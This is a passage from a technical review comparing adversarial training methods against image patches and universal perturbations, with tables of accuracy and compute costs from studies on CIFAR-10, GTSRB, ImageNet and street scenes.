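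Other researchers have used the name "meta adversarial training" for a different technique, which learns new categories from a few examples. *MAD* (2023), a benchmark for defences that also use meta-learning, cites both.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, describe MAT as one of a few early attempts at adversarial training with patches. They consider these methods promising but slow, and object that their designers didn't intend them for object detection. That is somewhat unfair to MAT, which Metzen and colleagues did test on a traffic-light detector. The detailed argument about cost concerns methods that search for the most harmful place for a patch, whereas MAT tries only a few random ones. For their own detectors, Li and colleagues dropped the stored patches and went back to perturbations made for each training image, using the single-pass shortcut from *Adversarial Training for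 Free!*

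## How is a model trained against patches made for each image?

MAT starts from stored patches and refines them on individual images. A simpler approach is to make a new patch from scratch for every training image, as Metzen et al. did for one of their baselines. Rao et al. and Wu et al. also train this way, but they search each image for a place where the patch does a lot of harm. Vax-a-Net pastes its patches in random places.

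### Moving the patch while optimising it

Rao and colleagues optimise a patch's pixels and its place together. Their patch measures 8×8 pixels on a 32×32 image, or 6.25% of the area, and it has to stay off the central 10×10 pixels so that it doesn't hide the object itself. For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Fill the patch with random pixel values and put it at a random place outside the centre.
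2. Paste it in and compute the loss on the correct label.
3. Take a sign step on the patch's pixels and clip them to the valid range.
4. Try the patch two pixels further up, down, left and right. If any of these moves gives a higher loss than step 2 did, make the best one, unless the patch would then overlap the centre.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the version that had the highest loss.

Suppose the loss is 1.2, and moving the patch up, down, left or right would change it to 1.1, 1.5, 1.3 or 0.9. The full search moves the patch down, where the loss is highest. A variant that needs less compute tries only one random direction per step, so it would move the patch half the time (down or left). The comparison is slightly biased towards moving, because the loss for the old place was computed before the latest pixel step.

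In training, the attack runs for 25 steps from a single random start. Half of each batch stays clean, and the model learns from both halves.

### What the location search adds

Rao and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs in 43 classes. They trained some networks with patches at a fixed place near the top left corner, some with patches at random places, and some with patches that moved. As a control, they trained one network with patches of unoptimised random pixels.

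The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the full-search attack. This attack made 33 attempts on each image, 30 with 100 steps and three with 1,000. An image counted as an error if any attempt succeeded.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random pixels, random place | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
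| Adversarial patch, fixed place | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial patch, random place | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial patch, one-direction search | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Adversarial patch, full search | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training with the patch in a fixed place worked badly. On GTSRB it was even worse than training on random pixels, probably because a patch in the corner used for training does little harm. The ordinary network still got 87.5% of signs right when the attacker had to use that corner, so training there did little to prepare a network for patches in more harmful places.

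Compared with random placement, the full search added 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on GTSRB. The one-direction search also added 6 points on GTSRB but almost nothing on CIFAR-10. None of these methods reduced clean accuracy much, and most slightly improved it. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with ordinary classification.

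The full search also uses five times as many forward passes as random placement, which could have gone into more pixel steps. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 forward passes per patch, random placement got 50 pixel steps, the one-direction search 25 and the full search only ten. On CIFAR-10, random placement then gave 64.3% accuracy under the full-search attack, compared with 37.2% and 43.5% for the two searches. This was also higher than the 54.9% in the table, which the full search reached with 125 forward passes.

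On GTSRB the one-direction search still did best, with 89.6% against 80.0% for random placement and 76.8% for the full search. Oddly, random placement did worse here with 50 pixel steps than with 25. Rao and colleagues trained one model per setting, so chance may account for differences of a few points. Placing a well-optimised patch at random therefore seems to be a strong alternative to searching for a location, at least on CIFAR-10.

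An attacker can still gain a lot by choosing where to put the patch. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made universal patches all over ImageNet images. At random places, two patches covering 5% of the image fooled an ordinary classifier on 39% and 32% of the images it otherwise got right. But 84% of images had at least one place where the first patch worked, and 94% had at least one where the second worked.

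The robust accuracies in the table are still upper limits, because attacks with more steps could lower them. Rao and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model trained with 25-step patches at random locations, again placing each patch at random and keeping it there. With three attempts per attack, the model's accuracy was 82% after 100 steps and 43% after 1,000.

Rao and colleagues also ran a limited test of universal patches, optimising them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and keeping each patch at the same place in every image. For the one target class they report, accuracy under attack was 25.2% for the ordinary model and 90.9% for the model trained with the full search. The second figure is almost the same as that model's clean accuracy, whereas image-specific patches reduced its accuracy to 54.9%. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because each patch stayed in one place and results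 are given for only one target class.

### Finding the place first

Running PGD at every possible place in an image would be far too slow. Wu and colleagues' method, "defense against occlusion attacks" (DOA), therefore first uses a plain grey rectangle to look for the most harmful place, then optimises the pixels inside the rectangle with PGD.

They choose where to put the grey rectangle in one of two ways. The exhaustive search slides the rectangle across the image in small jumps, computes the loss at each position and keeps the position with the highest loss. On a 32×32 road sign with jumps of two pixels, their algorithm tries 256 positions, each of which needs a forward pass. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls even a single loss computation at every possible position computationally prohibitive.

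The gradient-based search cuts down the list beforehand. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the unaltered image once, and then gives every place a sensitivity score

$$s(R)=\sum_{i\in R}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the set of pixels that the rectangle would cover. A high score means that small changes to these pixels would affect the loss strongly. Only the places with the highest scores (ten for road signs, 30 for faces) go on to the test with the grey rectangle.

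Both versions find a place where covering the image harms the model's prediction, which may not be the best place for adversarial pixels. Rao and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the actual patch, but their search compares only neighbouring places and can get stuck near its starting point.

### Results on glasses, stickers and universal patches

For face recognition, Wu and colleagues trained a network that distinguishes ten people, using rectangles that covered about 10% of the picture. The resulting models were much more robust to adversarial glasses than any model trained on whole-image perturbations, although glasses are not rectangular. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition, reports an 80% improvement over the undefended network. The gradient-based search did slightly worse than the exhaustive one. With enough PGD steps, square and elongated rectangles worked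 about equally well.

For road signs, the rectangles covered about 5% of the image. The table compares the best models of each kind, using 1,000 attack steps for the stickers.

| Training | All signs, clean | Stop signs with adversarial stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% |
| Whole-image perturbations | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Rectangles, gradient-based search | 95.8% | 84% |
| Rectangles, exhaustive search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

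With only 40 stop signs in the test, the results of the two searches differ by fewer than three signs. The loss of clean accuracy is better established because it was measured on more than 1,000 signs. Training with the exhaustive search lowers clean accuracy by 6 points, whereas Rao and colleagues' training does not lower it on similar pictures.

Patch position may explain this. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) covered parts of GTSRB signs with a blank 9×9 square. An ordinary network's error rate was about 3% when the square was at the edge but 50% to 59% when it was over the middle, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits. Wu and colleagues' exhaustive search can place patches over the centre, so the model then trains on signs that may no longer be readable. Rao and colleagues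 keep their patches away from the centre, so their results don't cover an attacker who puts a sticker there.

Wu and colleagues also tested universal patches, made with Brown and colleagues' method and pasted at random places and angles. They optimised these patches on only 27 faces or 15 road signs. The table gives accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers.

| Training | Faces, 5% | Faces, 10% | Faces, 20% | Faces, 25% | Signs, 5% | Signs, 10% | Signs, 20% |
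|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Whole-image perturbations | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
| Rectangles | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 72.3% |

Training on image-specific rectangles clearly carries over to these universal patches, including some larger than the rectangles used in training. The face model did well up to about twice the trained area, but beyond that its accuracy fell from 81% to 24%. The attack was also fairly weak, because a patch made from so few images is less likely to work on new ones. At the smallest patch size, it left the ordinary face model with 81% accuracy.

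### Whole-image training against physical patches

The middle row of that table is more surprising. Small universal patches did more damage to the face model trained on whole-image perturbations than to the ordinary model, even though the trained model still had 94% accuracy on clean images. With patches covering 5% of the picture, it got 48% of faces right, compared with 81% for the ordinary model. On road signs, whole-image training improved accuracy by 11 to 25 points at every patch size, but always by less than training on rectangles did.

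To give this kind of training a fair chance, Wu and colleagues tried bounds of 4 and 8, and either 7 or 50 PGD steps, which made little difference against the glasses. Training directly with a bound of 16 made no progress, so they also tried curriculum training, which starts with a bound of 4 and doubles it in stages. The whole-image models in both tables come from this curriculum training.

The curriculum model for road signs was 86.8% accurate under a 20-step whole-image attack with a bound of 8, twice its accuracy on stop signs with stickers. It did worse on the stickers because its training did not match that attack, not because it had failed to learn.

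Training on rectangles also gave face models little protection against whole-image attacks. Under such an attack with a bound of 4, they were at most 3.4% accurate, while the ordinary model was 1.7% accurate. Road-sign models trained on rectangles gained more, with 77% to 80% accuracy compared with 62% for the ordinary model.

Kimhi and colleagues found a modest benefit from whole-image training on ImageNet. Placed at random, one patch covering 5% of the picture fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 39% of images and an adversarially trained one on 36%. Two other patches of that size fooled the ordinary model on 32% and 33% of images, and the adversarially trained one on 24% and 21%. These ready-made patches were not optimised against the adversarially trained model, so an attacker with access to its weights could probably do better. Each rate also counts only images that the model classifies correctly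 without a patch, so it doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy. Whole-image training is therefore a poor substitute for training on patches, and sometimes doesn't help.

### Later tests and successors

Other researchers have retested Wu and colleagues' method. *FACESEC* reports that it works against adversarial glasses but fails against adversarial face masks.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) uses the method as a baseline for its own proposed defence, which moves the camera to get more views. On face recognition, the method failed almost completely. When the attacker knew the model and tried to pass as someone else, 90% to 97% of attacks succeeded, compared with 89% to 100% for the undefended model. Accuracy on clean faces fell from 89% to 80%.

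This failure may come largely from the training attack. It took ten steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so it could change a pixel by at most 20, or 8% of the range. Wu and colleagues' steps for faces added up to 200 or more, so their patches could become far stronger. On 3D models of objects, with settings adapted to that task, the same method reduced attack success from over 93% to about 7%. A stronger attack adapted to the defence still succeeded 60% of the time.

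Training on patches can also fail. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) applied it to networks that estimate distance from a pair of images, with 20 PGD steps for each training step. Two of the networks produced unusable predictions afterwards, and a lower learning rate didn't fix this. A third still worked well on clean images but remained vulnerable to patches found earlier by a different kind of attack.

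No recent work appears to have repeated Rao and colleagues' experiments, but Wei, Ruan and colleagues extended the location search in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023). They learn a probability distribution over harmful locations instead of searching for a single one, and train on patches placed at locations drawn from it. They found that these distributions are quite similar across models, so an attacker can learn one on their own model and use it to attack another.

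Saxena and colleagues train without adversarial patches. They cover parts of each road sign image with two blank squares and combine the trained network with PatchCleanser, a defence that compares the network's predictions under many such squares. If the prediction is correct for every pair of squares, no patch up to a certain size can change it. This guarantee held for 4.8% of the test signs with ordinary training and 60.0% with the new training. It covers any patch, including a universal one, that takes up at most 2.4% of the image, wherever it is placed. Rao and colleagues' 89% on GTSRB is higher and concerns larger patches, but a stronger attack could lower it.

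## How much computation does each kind of training need?

Most of the computation in training comes from running images forward and backward through the network, so counting these passes gives a good first estimate. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per weight update. Image-specific training with $K$ PGD steps takes $K+1$ of each, $K$ for the attack and one for the update. SAT takes the same number, and averaging gradients within a group adds almost no computation. UAT takes two of each, or one of each in its faster variant.

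MAT refines its stored patches for $K$ steps, so it also takes $K+1$ of each. If it first picks the most harmful of several stored patches, it needs $F$ more forward passes. With $F=1$ it just draws a patch at random, and this extra cost disappears. If a forward pass costs $c_f$ and a backward pass $c_b$, one MAT update with $F>1$ costs

$$(K+1)(c_f+c_b)+F\,c_f$$

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for each layer's inputs. The relative amounts of computation below assume this ratio, with $K=5$ and $F=5$. The last column gives the times that Metzen and colleagues measured with patches on Tiny ImageNet.

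| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative cost | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 11 h |
| UAT, low-cost variant | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| UAT | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Image-specific | 6 | 6 | 6 | about 47 h |
| SAT | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |
| MAT | 11 | 6 | 7.7 | about 48 h ($F$ not stated) |

Shafahi and colleagues report that UAT doubles the training time, and that training with seven PGD steps needs about four times as much computation as UAT. This agrees with the count, which gives two forward and two backward passes for UAT and eight of each for seven-step PGD. UAT needed little enough computation for them to train on the whole of ImageNet for 90 epochs.

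### Does the MAT timing fit the count?

On a single V100 graphics processor, MAT took about two days, one hour more than image-specific training on patches. Metzen and colleagues don't state which $F$ they timed. By the count, image-specific training takes as much computation as 18 forward passes per update, and choosing among five patches ($F=5$) adds another five. That would increase the training time by 28%, or about 13 hours. One extra hour is therefore far too little for $F=5$ but plausible for $F=1$.

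By this count, image-specific training also needs six times as much computation as ordinary training, but it took only 4.3 times as long. A likely reason is that an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so its backward pass may take only about as much computation as a forward pass. Five attack steps then take as much computation as ten forward passes, and the weight update takes as much as three. The total of 13, compared with 3 for ordinary training, gives 48 hours, very close to the measured time. On this estimate, MAT with $F=5$ would take about 66 hours. Metzen and colleagues say that $F=5$ does not need considerably more computation than image-specific training, which seems to understate an increase of 28% to 38%.

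The cheaper setting, $F=1$, gives up only 5 points of worst-case accuracy.

### What a good starting patch saves

Metzen and colleagues' full test attack takes 2,500 steps with 64 images each, which is as much work as 1,250 training steps with a batch of 128. If they ran it before every weight update, training would take more than a year on the same processor instead of 11 hours, assuming the attack processes images as fast as their ordinary training does.

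MAT needs only five steps because its stored patches are already effective against a very similar version of the model. Metzen and colleagues argue that PGD from a random start would need a very large number of steps $K$ to produce equally strong attacks, but they don't say how large.

The best evidence comes from comparing models trained with the same amount of computation. Starting MAT's stored patches from random pixels instead of real images lowered worst-case accuracy by 30 points without changing the number of passes. Image-specific training from random patches gave almost no robustness, although it takes as many passes as MAT with $F=1$. By contrast, reducing $K$ from five to one lowered accuracy by only 8 points while cutting the computation by about half.

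Extra steps from a random start can be a slow way to make an attack stronger. Rao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model they had trained on randomly placed, image-specific patches. They made three attempts per image with different numbers of steps.

| Steps per attempt | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors under attack | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |

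Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 made almost no difference, and it became much stronger only after several hundred. The model had trained on patches made with 25 steps, so it had probably learned to resist most of the patches that such a short search could find. More random starts helped the attack less than longer runs did. Thirty attempts of 100 steps caused an error rate of 33.0%, while three attempts of 1,000 steps, the same total, caused 57.2%.

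A defender can run long attacks when testing a finished model, because its weights no longer change. Metzen and colleagues tested every model with at least three versions of their attack, and tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum for each version. That makes at least 63 runs per model, each with 2,500 steps of 64 images, or at least 10 million forward and backward passes of single images. Ordinary training for 75 epochs on Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 images takes fewer, 7.5 million.

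### The price of a stock of perturbations

Defences that use a fixed or growing set of perturbations don't run attack steps within each weight update, but generating the set takes computation. Mummadi and colleagues compared two such defences with SAT and image-specific training on CIFAR-10, using whole-image perturbations. The totals below are the average time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs. For SAT and image-specific training, they exclude the ordinary training that came first.

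| Training | Time per epoch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific or SAT, four PGD steps | 189 s | 65 | 3.4 h |
| Precomputed sets (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 3,118 s | 25 | 21.7 h |
| Growing set (Pérolat and colleagues) | 3,840 s | 45 | 48 h |

For the precomputed sets, they made ten perturbations from 10,000 images, trained for five epochs and repeated this five times. For the growing set, they made one new perturbation from the entire training set at the start of each epoch. An epoch with the growing set took about an hour longer than one with SAT, and nearly all of that hour must have been spent making the new perturbation.

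But this extra time is largely due to the method used to make the perturbations. Both sets came from the slow DeepFool-based search, and stochastic PGD was 6 to 20 times faster in the ImageNet tests by Shafahi and colleagues. A similar speed-up here would cut the extra hour per epoch to between three and ten minutes. Training with the growing set would then be much closer in time to SAT, which takes about three minutes for a whole epoch.

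Patches for an object detector can need far more computation. On an RTX 4090, Lee and colleagues took 49.4 hours to optimise one patch on 23,453 images. Their incremental method used a sample of about 550 images at a time and produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each. Samples of about 250 images reduced the total to 52.25 hours and lowered the average attack success rate slightly, from 0.600 to 0.579.

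The 50 incremental patches used in training would take more than nine days to make at 4.5 hours each, while 50 separate runs of the ordinary method would take over three months. The trained detector was still vulnerable to newly optimised patches, so a defender who wanted to train on those too would have to make another set.

### The price of finding a place

An attack that also searches for a harmful place to put the patch needs extra forward passes for every training image. The table shows the number of passes per image for the road-sign attacks of Wu and colleagues, with 30 PGD steps, and for the attacks of Rao and colleagues, with 25. In the last column, a backward pass again counts as two forward passes.

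| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, random place | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Rao and colleagues, one-direction search | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Rao and colleagues, full search | 125 | 25 | 175 |
| Wu and colleagues, gradient-based search | 41 | 31 | 103 |
| Wu and colleagues, exhaustive search | 286 | 30 | 346 |

Rao and colleagues report that their two searches take two and five times as much computation as random placement, but they count only forward passes. Testing a neighbouring position requires no backward pass, so the factors are about 1.3 and 2.3 when backward passes are included.

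Counting backward passes also affects the comparison at 50 forward passes each, because random placement then had about twice as much computation as the full search (150 compared with 70). Random placement's advantage on CIFAR-10 still holds, since with 50 steps (150) it also did better than the full search with 25 steps (175). On the German road signs, the one-direction search did better than random placement with only two-thirds of the computation, so its advantage there is more impressive than the comparison at equal forward passes suggests.

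In Wu and colleagues' exhaustive search, testing the grey rectangle in 256 places accounts for about three-quarters of the computation. Using the gradient to pick ten candidates first reduces the whole attack's computation by about 70%. With the weight update included, each epoch then takes about 35 times as much computation as an ordinary one, compared with 116 times for the exhaustive search. This was feasible for Wu and colleagues because they trained for only five epochs on about 3,500 pictures of signs. Either search would be a serious obstacle on ImageNet, which has over a million training images.

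### Figures for larger models

Attacks on robot controllers show roughly how much computation one universal patch takes for a larger model. According to *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), an attack called UADA needs about 15 hours on one H100 to make a patch for a single set of robot tasks, against models that turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. *PASA-KV* (2026) adapts UADA and two similar attacks to three controllers of a different type. One patch took between 3 and 9 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor), depending mostly on the controller. The paper also introduces a more selective attack, which took about 2.4 GPU-hours on one of these controllers, including the time spent choosing what to attack.

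These figures are for making a patch against fixed weights and don't include any training. At 15 hours each, 50 patches would take about a month on one processor, and even a single patch would take far too long to remake after every weight update.

*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports computing times for both an attack and the training that uses it, although the training is meant to reduce hallucinations, not to resist patches. The method alters 3,000 images with 100 PGD steps each and then fine-tunes LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a seven-billion-weight model that answers questions about pictures. On one A100, altering the images took about 12 hours, more than 20 times as long as the fine-tuning, which took 32 minutes.

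The attack would take under 40 minutes, about as long as the fine-tuning, if it used five steps per image instead of 100. Stored starting points might make such a short attack strong enough, as they do in MAT. But this method computes its altered images only once, before fine-tuning, and it would have to repeat the attack in every epoch to account for the changing weights.

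## Which training resists faint universal perturbations better?

Three teams have trained models on universal or shared whole-image perturbations as well as image-specific ones, then attacked the models with universal perturbations. Their results seem to conflict, since UAT did better than image-specific training in one comparison and worse in another. The comparisons differ in perturbation size, attacker effort and how the teams measured robustness. All the image-specific training used whole-image perturbations, not patches.

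### CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8

Shafahi and colleagues trained the same type of large network on CIFAR-10 by several methods, each with $\varepsilon=8$. They then optimised new universal perturbations with the same bound against each finished model. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
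| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 86.0 |
| Image-specific, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 40.4 |
| Image-specific, seven PGD steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 1.2 |
| UAT, low-cost variant | 93.5% | 86.1% | 7.4 |
| UAT with the Adam optimiser | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.7 |
| UAT with sign steps | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.7 |

Under attack, a model trained by UAT with sign steps is 5.7 points more accurate than one given seven-step image-specific training, and its training takes only about a quarter of the computation. But this lead comes entirely from its accuracy on unaltered images, which is about 6 points higher, and the attack lowers its accuracy slightly more than the other model's. With a bound of 8, universal perturbations do so little harm to either model that the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. The lead is still useful to anyone who expects attacks of this size, but it doesn't show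 that UAT makes a model harder to fool.

One-step image-specific training did far worse than UAT, though it takes about as much computation. The resulting model was 95.2% accurate against the one-step attack it trained on, but 0% accurate against PGD with 20 steps. Image-specific robustness carries over to universal attacks only if training finds perturbations nearly as harmful as the worst ones, and a single step evidently did not find them.

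### ImageNet, without an image-specific baseline

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used a bound of 10 and trained AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| UAT | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| UAT, low-cost variant | 48.4% | 28.3% |

UAT reduced accuracy on clean images by 7 points here, a larger loss than on CIFAR-10. The variant that uses less compute also fell further behind. A larger network, ResNet-101, kept 74.4% accuracy under attack after UAT, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training. The paper doesn't report that network's clean accuracy after UAT, so it is unclear how much was lost.

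Shafahi and colleagues explain that they had no image-specific model to compare with because no ImageNet model could resist image-specific perturbations with a bound of 10. A bound of 2 is often enough to considerably damage an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so image-specific defences concentrate on smaller perturbations than universal ones do. The computation needed for image-specific training on a data set this large was another obstacle.

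However, a model can be a useful baseline for universal attacks even if it fails against image-specific ones. On CIFAR-10, the image-specific model had only 45.8% accuracy under image-specific PGD but 86.1% under the universal attack. A model trained with a large bound on ImageNet might likewise fail against image-specific attacks but do well against universal ones, which are easier to resist. Mummadi and colleagues trained image-specific models with bounds of up to 26 on part of ImageNet, and all resisted universal perturbations better than the ordinary network.

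### Comparing models with equal clean accuracy

For each model, Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest bound $\varepsilon$ at which a universal perturbation causes errors on at least 75% of images. They ran ten rounds of binary search, trying a smaller bound after each success and a larger one after each failure. They call the resulting value, on a scale of 0 to 255, the model's universal robustness. Like a measured robust accuracy, it is an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

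They also varied the training, fine-tuning the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network with nine bounds from 2 to 26 and four weights for the perturbed images. This gives 36 models for each sharedness (1, 8 and 64). A sharedness of 1 is image-specific training.

In all 36 settings, image-specific training made the model more robust to universal perturbations than SAT did, but also lowered its clean accuracy more. With a training bound of 8 and the highest weight, for example, image-specific training gave 83.0% clean accuracy and a universal robustness of 50.6, while SAT with a sharedness of 64 gave 91.4% and 32.9. A comparison at a single setting would therefore be hard to interpret.

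Comparing models is most useful when their clean accuracy is similar, so the table shows the highest universal robustness each method reached at or above a given clean accuracy.

| Clean accuracy of at least | Image-specific training | SAT, sharedness 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 93.25% (the ordinary network's) | – | 22.7 |
| 92% | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| 91% | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| 89% | 42.1 | 44.1 |
| 87% | 42.1 | 46.1 |
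| 85% | 46.1 | 51.1 |

The ordinary network's robustness was 14.9, so SAT raised it by about half without any loss of accuracy. No image-specific model kept that much accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues put SAT's advantage at about 5 units of $\varepsilon$ for equal clean accuracy. In the table it ranges from 1.5 to just over 5, which is consistent but fairly small compared with the improvement from either method. A sharedness of 8 gave results similar to image-specific training.

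The early defences, which used precomputed or slowly growing sets of perturbations, did worse than image-specific training and SAT. Mummadi and colleagues repeated the test with the older DeepFool-based search and a fixed bound of 20, to check that SAT had not just adapted to stochastic PGD. SAT with a sharedness of 64 again did better than image-specific training and both early defences.

Image-specific training is the better choice for a defender who cares only about universal robustness. Its highest robustness value was 95.6, at a clean accuracy of 64%, whereas no SAT model with a sharedness of 64 exceeded 54.1. But such values have little to do with faint perturbations. In one illustration, a perturbation large enough to defeat a strongly trained SAT model hides a cat completely, and Mummadi and colleagues acknowledge that a person couldn't classify the picture either.

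The absolute values may also be too high. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified over 90% of images at a bound of 8, while the one used here reached a 75% error rate only at 14.9. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. The attack used here was also modest, with 200 steps of 16 images each, and may have missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

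In their ImageNet experiment, Mummadi and colleagues used 200 classes at full resolution, about 259,000 training images, and a sharedness of 32. The ordinary network had 77.6% clean accuracy and a universal robustness of 8.4. SAT raised the robustness to about 15 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 with a loss of 5 percentage points. Image-specific training reached only 23.9, and its accuracy was slightly lower still, at 71.8%.

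SAT was clearly ahead at accuracies between 67% and 74%. Above that the two methods were about level, with a robustness of 20.2 for an image-specific model at 74.8% accuracy and 19.7 for a SAT model at 75.2%. The measurements are noisy, so differences of one or two units mean little. In one series of image-specific models, raising the training bound from 6 to 10 lowered the measured robustness from 23.9 to 13.9, although training on larger perturbations should normally increase it.

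### A trade-off in street scenes

Mummadi and colleagues also tested both methods on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. A targeted attack had to make the network output the labels of one street scene for every picture, with at least 95% of the pixels matching. An untargeted attack only had to make the labels wrong.

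They chose one model of each kind with nearly the same mean intersection-over-union on clean pictures, about 45%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary network. This score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The other rows give the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which each attack succeeded, so higher values are better for the defender.

| | Ordinary training | Image-specific training | SAT |
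|---|---|---|---|
| Clean performance | 49.3% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Universal attack, chosen scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal attack, any errors | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Image-specific attack, chosen scene | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

SAT almost doubled resistance to universal attacks compared with image-specific training, but gave only about half as much resistance to image-specific attacks. Accuracy was held nearly constant here, so the tradeoff is between the two kinds of robustness, rather than between accuracy and universal robustness as on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

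The two models had trained with different bounds, 8 for image-specific training and 30 for SAT. This is partly the point of the comparison, since SAT reduces clean performance less and can therefore use larger perturbations. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of sharing perturbations alone. An image-specific model trained with a bound of 30 might have been more robust to universal attacks, with lower clean performance. The experiment also used only one model of each kind and tested the universal attack on 16 pictures. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, though its direction agrees with the other experiments.

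### Erasing features and adding them

Mummadi and colleagues' reason for using SAT also explains this trade-off. An image-specific attacker can both erase a picture's features and add new ones, whereas a universal attacker can only add new ones.

To see why, suppose the bound is 8 and the perturbation brightens one pixel by 8 and darkens the pixel to its right by 8.

| | Before | Difference | After | Difference |
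|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1, right side brighter | 100, 120 | 20 | 108, 112 | 4 |
| Picture 2, left side brighter | 120, 100 | 20 | 128, 92 | 36 |
| Picture 3, no edge | 110, 110 | 0 | 118, 102 | 16 |

The perturbation nearly erases the edge in picture 1 but makes the one in picture 2 much stronger. If edges run in both directions equally often, no fixed perturbation can weaken them on average. But a fixed perturbation can add a new edge to every picture that is smooth there. An image-specific attacker would reverse the perturbation's signs for picture 2 and nearly erase that edge too.

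Image-specific training teaches a model to resist perturbations that erase features as well as those that add them. Resisting erasure probably requires the model to stop using some of the subtle features that help it classify clean images, which would explain the larger loss of accuracy. SAT avoids most of this loss.

The only direct evidence for this explanation is a visual comparison of perturbations for one street scene. The universal perturbation added stronger patterns of the attacker's chosen scene than the image-specific one did. Mummadi and colleagues didn't measure how much of an attack's effect comes from erasing and how much from adding.

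Training also changes the errors that a universal attack causes. On the ImageNet subset, an untargeted perturbation made the ordinary network give nearly every picture the same wrong label. After either kind of training, the wrong labels were spread over many classes. The ordinary network was apparently vulnerable to a single added pattern that overrode almost everything else in a picture, and both methods removed that weakness.

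### UAT models under image-specific attack

If universal training mainly teaches a model to resist added features, it should help only partly against an attacker who can also erase them. Results in an appendix by Shafahi and colleagues are consistent with this. Under PGD with 20 steps and a bound of 8, their UAT model for CIFAR-10 kept 17.2% accuracy, the image-specific model 45.8%, and the ordinary model 0%. Under a single gradient step, the UAT model kept 37.3% and the image-specific model 56.2%.

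The 17.2% is well above zero, even though UAT never fits a perturbation to an individual image. A longer attack could lower the figure. But perturbations computed for the other models left the UAT model with at least 70% accuracy, so they were much less effective than those computed for it directly. This is some evidence that the PGD result doesn't come from misleading gradients, a common reason a model looks robust when it isn't.

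UAT with the Adam optimiser kept only 2.6% accuracy under the same image-specific attack, yet under universal attack it was almost as accurate as UAT with sign steps (91.6% against 91.8%). Universal robustness is therefore a poor guide to image-specific robustness. Sign steps as large as the bound can move the perturbation a long way with each batch, so training may have included more varied perturbations, although the experiment doesn't test this.

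The erase-or-add explanation fits one of Shafahi and colleagues' results less well. When they attacked their UAT model with much larger image-specific perturbations (a bound of 30), the altered pictures often showed clear features of another class. If the model had fully learned to resist added features, the attack should have relied more on erasing. But 30 is almost four times the bound used in training, so the model may not have learned to resist additions that strong.

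### A stronger attack on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues compared image-specific training, UAT and MAT on Tiny ImageNet with a bound of 20. They used the same network and strong attacks as for patches, including starts from real images, but scaled down the brightness range to fit the bound. The table gives each method's average accuracy over five models.

| Training | Clean | Random start | Real-image start | Low-frequency | Transfer | Worst |
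|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
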